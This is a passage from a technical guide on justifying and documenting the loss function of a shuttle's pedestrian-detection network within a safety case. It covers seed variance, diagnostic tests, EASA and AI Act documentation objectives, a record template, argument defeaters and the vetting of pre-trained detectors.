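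Models can even differ on familiar data without any difference in their scores. Kortus and colleagues, whose particle-tracking networks disagreed about individual protons, measure this with the share of cases d in which two models give different answers. For two models with error rates e₁ and e₂, it must satisfy

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ d ≤ min(e₁ + e₂, 1)

They rescale d so that 0 is the lowest possible disagreement and 1 the highest. Two shuttle networks that each miss 5 pedestrians in 1,000 could miss the same five people, which gives a rescaled value of 0, or ten different people, which gives 1. If they share two misses, they disagree about six pedestrians, so d is 0.6% and the rescaled value is 0.6. The two networks have the same expected cost from misses, but three of the five pedestrians each one misses are detected by the other.

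The makers can look for such differences by deliberately changing the conditions in stress tests. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background, and suggest altering backgrounds or other irrelevant parts of the input to detect such shortcuts. The shuttle's makers could remove the shadows at pedestrians' feet, or paste the same pedestrian onto wet and dry roads, and check that the probability barely changes.

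The makers should run these tests on several seeds of each candidate loss. If the miss rate in the rain varies from 1% to 6% between seeds of the same loss, a 1-point difference between two losses is weak evidence that one is better. Recordings made in the rain would then probably help more than a different loss, because training on them favors models that work in the rain. The makers could also pick the seed that does best in the stress tests, but they would need new stress tests to confirm the result.

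### Tracing a symptom to its cause

Full Stack Deep Learning (2019), a course on building machine-learning systems, lists common causes for each way that a tiny-batch test can fail. If the error goes up, for example, the usual cause is a wrong sign in the loss or gradient. But the same symptom can have several causes. Poor performance may also come from noisy labels, too few examples or a mismatch between the training and test data, according to the course's *Lecture 7*. The table below pairs each symptom with a test that checks whether the loss or one of these other causes is responsible.

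| Symptom | Likely cause in the loss | Test to separate it from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting loss is wrong | Doubled sigmoid or unexpected scaling of weights | Calculate the loss by hand for one frame. If it matches, check the starting bias and the class shares. |
| Loss rises on a tiny batch | Wrong sign | Cut the learning rate a thousandfold. If the loss still rises, suspect the sign, not the optimiser. |
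| Loss becomes infinite or NaN | Logarithm of zero | Recompute the loss from the last finite logits in 64-bit arithmetic. If the logits had already grown huge, suspect the learning rate. If the inputs contain NaN, suspect the data. |
| Loss stalls on a tiny batch | Clipped loss, doubled sigmoid or mismatched arrays | Print the slope for the worst example. If it has the right sign and size, try a higher learning rate and remove penalties. |
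| Loss oscillates | High curvature from large weights or a tiny predicted spread | Lower the learning rate. If the oscillation continues, look for shuffled labels. |
| A rare group doesn't improve | Easy frames dominate the gradient | Measure the group's gradient share. If it is already large, check its labels and record more examples. |
| Probabilities are all too high | Uncorrected severity weight | Fit a and b on frames with the same mix as the training data. If a is near zero there, the mix has changed in service. |
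| Validation loss and accuracy both rise | Cross-entropy is responding to a few confident errors | Inspect the frames with the highest loss. If their labels are wrong, correct them. If not, try recalibration. |
| Scores are good but stress tests fail | The loss doesn't rule out a shortcut | Compare several seeds and alter the backgrounds. If every seed fails, look for a gap in the recordings. |

A single mistake can produce more than one symptom. For example, a weight of 100 on pedestrian frames can make the loss oscillate and raise every probability. Lowering the learning rate may stop the oscillation but leave the probabilities wrong. The makers should instead remove the weight, leave everything else unchanged and repeat both tests.

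## What the safety case should record

Before a trained network runs on a vehicle, developers convert it into a form suited to the onboard computer. EASA's guidance for Level 1 and 2 applications notes that developers can safely remove gradients and other data needed only for training at this point. The file on the shuttle therefore contains the network's parameters but nothing about the loss that shaped them. If the shuttle hits someone in three years, an investigator can run the network on the recorded frames to see its outputs. But the investigator needs a written record to find out why training allowed the error, and that record is hard to reconstruct once the engineers have left the project.

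### What regulators and standards ask for

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on AI mentions the loss in two objectives. Under LM-02, applicants should capture their requirements for the training process, including "cost/loss function selection describing the link to the performance metrics". They describe this in their planning documents, so they should have reasons for their choice before they have results. Under LM-05, they should provide the training results, including curves for both the loss and the error metrics. A reviewer needs both curves because cross-entropy can fall while the number of misses rises.

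Other objectives add to this record. Under LM-09, applicants feed the final test performance back into the safety assessment and explain any divergence in the metrics. Under LM-11, they analyse how stable training is when they change the data, the random starting point or the settings.

Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA doesn't specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. An applicant could answer LM-02 by writing that lower cross-entropy usually goes with higher accuracy. That describes a link between the loss and a metric, but a component could pass on accuracy by always reporting an empty road.

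Issue 02 is guidance, not law. The draft rules are in NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. It proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them by 10 September. A second proposal, which will link the general framework to the existing rules for each area of aviation, had not appeared by then either. In *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, Bailey (2025) expected it in 2026.

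EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, which may operate without a person present. Until EASA adopts a final version, an applicant with a supervised-learning component should cite Issue 02 by number.

In 2024, EASA also expected to draw on ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard that two aerospace standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, were then writing jointly. A safety case that relies on it should state which draft or edition the makers used.

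The AI Act applies beyond aviation. Under its Annex IV, the technical documentation for high-risk systems has to cover the main design choices, the reasons for them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". The shuttle's network minimises cross-entropy, but the braking rule then applies a threshold that reflects injuries, so the part on optimisation should describe both.

The start dates for the Act's high-risk duties have moved to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The first date applies to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and the second to AI in regulated products. Aviation and type-approved road vehicles come under the Act mainly through their own sector's rules, so Annex IV may apply to the shuttle only indirectly.

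Two British documents are closer to an engineer's daily work. The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues includes a model development log, in which developers record and justify their decisions as they create the model. Its journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), adds that assurance should run in parallel with development. A log kept alongside development has dated entries, including entries for ideas that failed.

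The other document, SCSC (2022), comes from the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network. The club asks developers to consider how the loss relates to the intended behaviour, and says they should not choose an algorithm arbitrarily or only because it is familiar. It also suggests that they investigate training settings in a structured way. The club admits that its objectives have a stronger basis in theory than in practice.

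ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles, includes a clause on assurance arguments, where a loss record could serve as evidence. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), on functional safety and AI, is a technical report, so it gives advice, not requirements. Even with both documents, the makers will probably have to judge for themselves whether a loss is suitable.

### A record for the shuttle

The table is a template with illustrative figures. The first nine rows can be completed before the main training run, apart from details such as the stopping point. The rest come from the results.

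| Entry | Shuttle record |
|---|---|
| Exact formula | Pedestrian: cross-entropy, computed from the logit in 32-bit arithmetic. Distance: pinball loss in metres with α = 0.1, only for frames with a pedestrian. Training objective: average cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the average pinball loss. |
| Code version | Loss module 2.3. The training log stores its identifier and the library versions. |
| Outputs and target quantities | Probability that a pedestrian is in the braking zone. The 0.1 quantile of the distance to the nearest pedestrian. |
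| ML safety requirements | Miss at most 1 in 100 pedestrians in the zone. Overstate the distance by more than 4.5 m for at most 1 in 100. Show both with 95% confidence. |
| Metrics | Share of encounters missed at the braking threshold. Share of encounters with a distance overstated by more than 4.5 m. |
| Error costs and source | Miss: 100. Needless stop: 1. Overstating by 6 m: 30. Understating by 6 m: 1. Source: hazard analysis, issue 4. |
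| Weights | None on examples. Training recordings keep the 5% share of pedestrian frames found in service. |
| Surrogate and known gap | Cross-entropy can fall while misses rise. The pinball loss penalises small overestimates that do no harm, and has no sudden rise at 4.5 m. |
| Optimiser settings | Adam, learning rate 0.001, batches of 256, starting bias of −2.9, five seeds. Stopped at the lowest refinement error, then temperature scaling with β = 0.8. |
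| Decision rule | Brake above 0.004. Set on validation encounters to meet the limit on misses. |
| Rejected alternatives | Weight of 100 on pedestrians: 5 misses per 1,000, against 4 without it at the same rate of needless stops. Focal loss: distorts small probabilities. Squared error for distance: reports the mean. |
| Test results | 12 misses in 3,000 fresh encounters (95% interval 0.2% to 0.7%). 15 distances overstated by more than 4.5 m (0.3% to 0.8%). |
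| Limits | Dry weather, daylight, campus roads, up to 20 km/h. Too few wheelchair users to report a result. |
| Changes that reopen the decision | Higher speed, new braking rule, new camera, compressed network, different mix of pedestrians, any collision or fall. |

Some entries that look trivial affect training. The factor of 0.1 in the first row controls how much the distance output influences the shared layers of the network, and the right value depends on the unit of distance. If a programmer later changes the unit from metres to centimetres, the pinball loss becomes 100 times as large and dominates training, even though the name of the loss hasn't changed.

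Filling in the table can also reveal that nobody deliberately chose a value. Setting α to 0.1 makes overestimates nine times as bad as underestimates, but in the hazard analysis a 6-metre overestimate is 30 times as bad as a 6-metre underestimate, which would suggest α = 1/31, or about 0.03. The test result is within the limit, so α = 0.1 may be acceptable, but the figure of nine has no source. The makers should train with both values, compare the expected harm, and mark the entry as open until they have done so.

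The safety case should record why the braking threshold is 0.004, when the error costs alone would put it at 0.0099. At 0.0099 the network misses about 8 pedestrians in 1,000, and with 3,000 encounters the upper end of the confidence interval for the miss rate is about 1.2%, which is over the limit. At 0.004 the makers can show that they meet the limit. Without this entry, a later engineer could recalculate 0.0099 from the hazard table, assume that 0.004 was a mistake and change the software.

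The last row needs concrete triggers, such as a change in the speed limit. If the campus raises the limit to 25 km/h, the shuttle needs about 15.5 metres to stop, so a braking zone of 15 metres is too short. The network would still estimate probabilities for the 15-metre zone because its training labels were based on that zone, and changing the threshold would not correct this.

Compressing the network is a less obvious trigger. In LM-06, EASA asks applicants to assess any optimisation that may affect the model's behaviour, such as quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer digits. If the shuttle stores its probability in 8 bits, the possible values are about 0.0039 apart. A probability of 0.005 rounds to 0.0039, just below the threshold, so the shuttle does not brake. It would brake only when the original probability exceeded about 0.006.

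### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Besides a record of what the makers did, the safety case needs an argument that their work was enough. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to diagram an argument. Paterson and colleagues describe the diagram as showing context and assumptions as well as claims and evidence.

For the shuttle, the claim about the loss might be that training with the recorded objective is a suitable way to produce a network that meets its two safety requirements on dry campus roads in daylight. The table breaks this claim down and adds possible defeaters, which are reasons a claim could be false even though its evidence is genuine.

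| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error costs reflect the hazards. | Hazard analysis | The ratio of 100 is a guess. | The limit on misses sets the threshold. It is stricter than the cost table for any ratio below 249. |
| The pedestrian output is a probability. | Proof that cross-entropy is proper | The network is overconfident on new frames. | Of 20,000 fresh frames with outputs near 0.004, 91 contained pedestrians. The expected number was 80, with a standard deviation of 9. |
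| The program computes the recorded loss. | Gradient check and a calculation by hand | The final run used different code. | The log of the final run contains the same code identifier. |
| Training reduced the dangerous errors. | Curves of the loss and the misses for each hazard group | Some groups are too small to have a meaningful curve. | Open for wheelchair users. |
| The test result is not luck. | List of every candidate trained | Someone saw the test results and tried again. | The makers record new test encounters after every such attempt. |

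The proof in the second row holds even for a badly calibrated network, so only measurements on new frames can resolve the defeater. A reviewer should look for this pattern elsewhere, because a theorem can make a claim look better supported than it is.

The fourth row has no answer yet. Goal Structuring Notation has a symbol for an undeveloped part of an argument, and the makers should use it here. A limit works only if someone can enforce it, so the makers can't close the issue by adding "wheelchair users" to the list of limits. The operator can enforce a rain limit by keeping the shuttle in its garage, but it has no way to keep wheelchair users off the campus. The makers need more recordings before the shuttle enters service.

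Even a complete argument of this kind supports only one branch of the safety case. Paterson and colleagues stress that safety claims hold only for a given system, role and environment. For example, if the shuttle's brakes take two seconds to respond instead of half a second, it will still hit people even if every row in the table is true.

### Repairing a weak justification

The entry for the loss often reads something like "Cross-entropy, standard for this task". This has some value, because wide use means that many people have tested the library code and know how the loss behaves. SCSC accepts references to published work as part of the justification for an algorithm, but expects that developers will probably need experiments too.

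But the same sentence can justify a bad choice. Squared error is standard for predicting a distance and focal loss is common in object detectors, but neither suits the shuttle's two outputs. A statement that would also be true of an unsuitable loss does not justify the choice.

Paterson and colleagues describe a similar risk with whole arguments. Reusing an argument saves effort and spreads good practice, but the result can be dangerous if the argument doesn't suit the new system. Their remedy is a pattern with marked gaps that developers must fill with facts about their own system. A pattern for the loss would have gaps for the output, the decision that uses it, the target quantity, the known gap and the evidence. Filled in for the pedestrian output, it might read:

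> The braking software compares this output with 0.004, so the output has to be a probability. The expected cross-entropy is lowest when the network reports the true probability. With focal loss, an ideal network would report a true probability of 0.004 as about 0.11. A network with lower cross-entropy can still miss more pedestrians, so we chose between trained networks by their misses at the 0.004 threshold. The chosen network missed 12 pedestrians in 3,000 fresh encounters. This justification fails if the software stops treating the output as a probability.

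A reviewer can challenge each sentence by checking the threshold in the software, repeating the calculation for focal loss or asking how the makers recorded the encounters. The makers might still choose cross-entropy after this work, as most teams would, but they will know when to stop using it.

### Process evidence and test evidence

Some engineers would regard most of this record as a waste of time, because the shuttle runs a fixed set of parameters that two different losses could in principle have produced. They would say that what matters is whether the network detects pedestrians, not how the makers trained it or how well they justified the loss. Research on underspecification supports this view, since it shows that the loss alone doesn't determine how a network behaves.

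For some components the objection is nearly right. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI-based tool may not need qualification (formal approval for its use) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A network that replaces a finite table could come close to meeting this condition, because its makers can compare it with every entry. But the collision-avoidance networks of Julian and colleagues responded badly to penalties applied in flight because of their asymmetric loss, even though they agreed well with their table.

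The shuttle's makers can't test every possible frame, and many accidents involve events too rare to show up in testing. To show with 95% confidence that the component causes fewer than one serious collision per 100,000 hours, they would need about 300,000 hours without one. Ten shuttles each running 10 hours a day would take more than eight years to reach that total, and any change to the network could restart the count. Simulation is faster, but the result depends on whether the simulated pedestrians look and behave like real ones.

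Knowing the loss can help when a failure is too rare for testing to find reliably. Suppose the makers had trained the network to estimate distance using squared error, and that a pedestrian half hidden by a hedge appears in 1 encounter in 10,000. A test of 3,000 encounters has about a 74% chance of containing no such pedestrian, so the network would probably pass. A reviewer who reads in the safety case that the target quantity is the mean can still predict the failure.

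The safety case should also list the rejected losses, because a reviewer has no other way to tell whether the makers used the test data to choose the loss. EASA warns that returning to training after a failed test may invalidate the test data, so that the applicant needs a new, independent set. If the makers tried ten losses and reported the one with the best test result, their 12 misses in 3,000 would understate the true miss rate.

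Process evidence has a serious weakness of its own, which is that it doesn't produce a failure rate. EASA's LM-04 asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do in service than in training. One classic bound on this gap is

√[(d log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. With a million independent frames, δ = 0.05 and a d of only 1,000, the gap could be as large as 8.7 percentage points. The shuttle's limit on misses is 1 point, and a camera network would have a far larger d. EASA itself concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks without an unreasonable amount of data.

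A network's frozen parameters fully determine what it does, so EASA's statement in the same conference paper that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it" is too strong if taken literally. But any reason to expect good behaviour on untested frames does depend on the learning process. Such reasons are useful, but they are weaker evidence than a measurement. If the tests show overstated distances, the makers should believe the tests over even a sound argument for the pinball loss.

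The makers have to rely on safeguards outside the network for events that neither tests nor arguments about training can cover. A lower speed limit near the school gate, or a bumper that stops the shuttle on contact, limits the harm from a missed pedestrian whatever loss function they used.

### How much of the record is enough

Not every model warrants all fourteen rows. EASA wants the effort to match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. SCSC allows developers to cover an objective superficially if they give a structured argument, with evidence, for doing so.

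Aviation grades equipment and software by the harm that a failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic effects down to level E for none. EASA uses these levels to restrict which methods applicants may use, as well as to set what they must document. It currently limits unsupervised learning, which trains without correct answers, to level D items and their equivalents. One reason is that applicants may find it harder to provide generalisation bounds for such models. EASA's current guidance also excludes systems that continue to learn in service, where the loss would keep changing the parameters after approval.

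The shuttle company might have three kinds of model. The first predicts when tyres will wear out, and a mechanic inspects the tyres every week anyway. For this model, the formula, code version, target quantity and test result are enough. The second is a pedestrian detector on a shuttle with a separate sensor that can stop the shuttle on its own. This model needs the whole record, but testing only one or two alternative losses could be enough. The third is the same detector without the separate sensor. For this model, the company should also have a second team derive the target quantity, repeat the gradient check and search for defeaters.

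The makers have to be careful about what they count as a separate sensor. The radar in the SMIRK braking system doesn't reduce reliance on the camera model for avoiding missed detections, because a wrong answer from the model is enough to prevent braking. A radar that could stop the vehicle without confirmation from the camera model would reduce that reliance.

The safety case should record the formula, the code version and the sampling of the training data at every level. Saving them takes a few minutes, and they may be impossible to recover later. Even the low-risk tyre model could take on a more important role, for example if the company cancels the weekly inspections to save money.

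### Pre-trained components

Many teams buy or download a trained network and may not know which loss function was used to train it. What they need to find out depends on whether they will train the network further.

If the makers take a network trained on general photographs, add their own two outputs, and train the whole network with the losses in their record, those losses set the target quantities. The original loss still matters because it influenced which features the network learned to extract. For example, some training methods reward a network for giving the same internal features to a photograph at different levels of zoom, which helps it recognise a dog at any size. But the shuttle judges distance partly by how tall a person looks, so a network that has learned to ignore size starts at a disadvantage. Further training may correct this, and the makers can check by comparing the network's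 distance errors with those of a second network with a different origin.

A complete detector that the makers use as supplied is harder to justify. A "confidence" of 0.11 could mean a probability of 0.11 if the supplier used cross-entropy, or about 0.004 if the supplier used focal loss. The makers should treat the number as a score with no known meaning until they compare it with outcomes on their own recordings. To estimate a frequency near 0.004 to within about 10%, they need around 100 pedestrians at that score, which means about 25,000 frames.

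Recalibration can correct the scale of the scores but can't restore information that the supplier's loss removed. If the supplier used the hinge loss, for example, the scores may not separate moderate probabilities from tiny ones. If they don't, the makers should reject the detector for this use.

Updates are a particular danger because they can change the probability that a score represents without changing the score's name or range. Suppose the makers find that a score of 0.11 corresponds to a true probability of 0.4%, and they set the threshold at 0.11. A year later the supplier replaces focal loss with cross-entropy and advertises better accuracy. A score of 0.11 now corresponds to a probability of 11%, so the shuttle drives on when there is a 10% chance of a pedestrian in its path. The purchase contract should require notice of any change to the loss, the weights or the training data,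 and the makers should still repeat the calibration test for every new version.

SCSC warns that a bought network may contain a backdoor, a hidden fault that appears only in very specific circumstances and that ordinary testing is unlikely to find. It therefore expects an explicit justification for any pre-trained model, and suggests obtaining models from trusted sources through a channel that protects their integrity. It also says that a supplier's own tests give little confidence if the intended use differs significantly from the conditions tested. For example, a detector that did well on motorways may never have been tested on crowds of students walking between lectures.

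The makers should send the supplier the first nine rows of the template and ask for as many answers as possible. Where the supplier refuses, they should record "unknown" rather than guess from what is usual for such products. If too many important entries are unknown, the makers shouldn't let the detector cancel a stop. They can still use it to request extra braking, alongside a component whose training they can explain, as long as the needless stops stay within their own limit.
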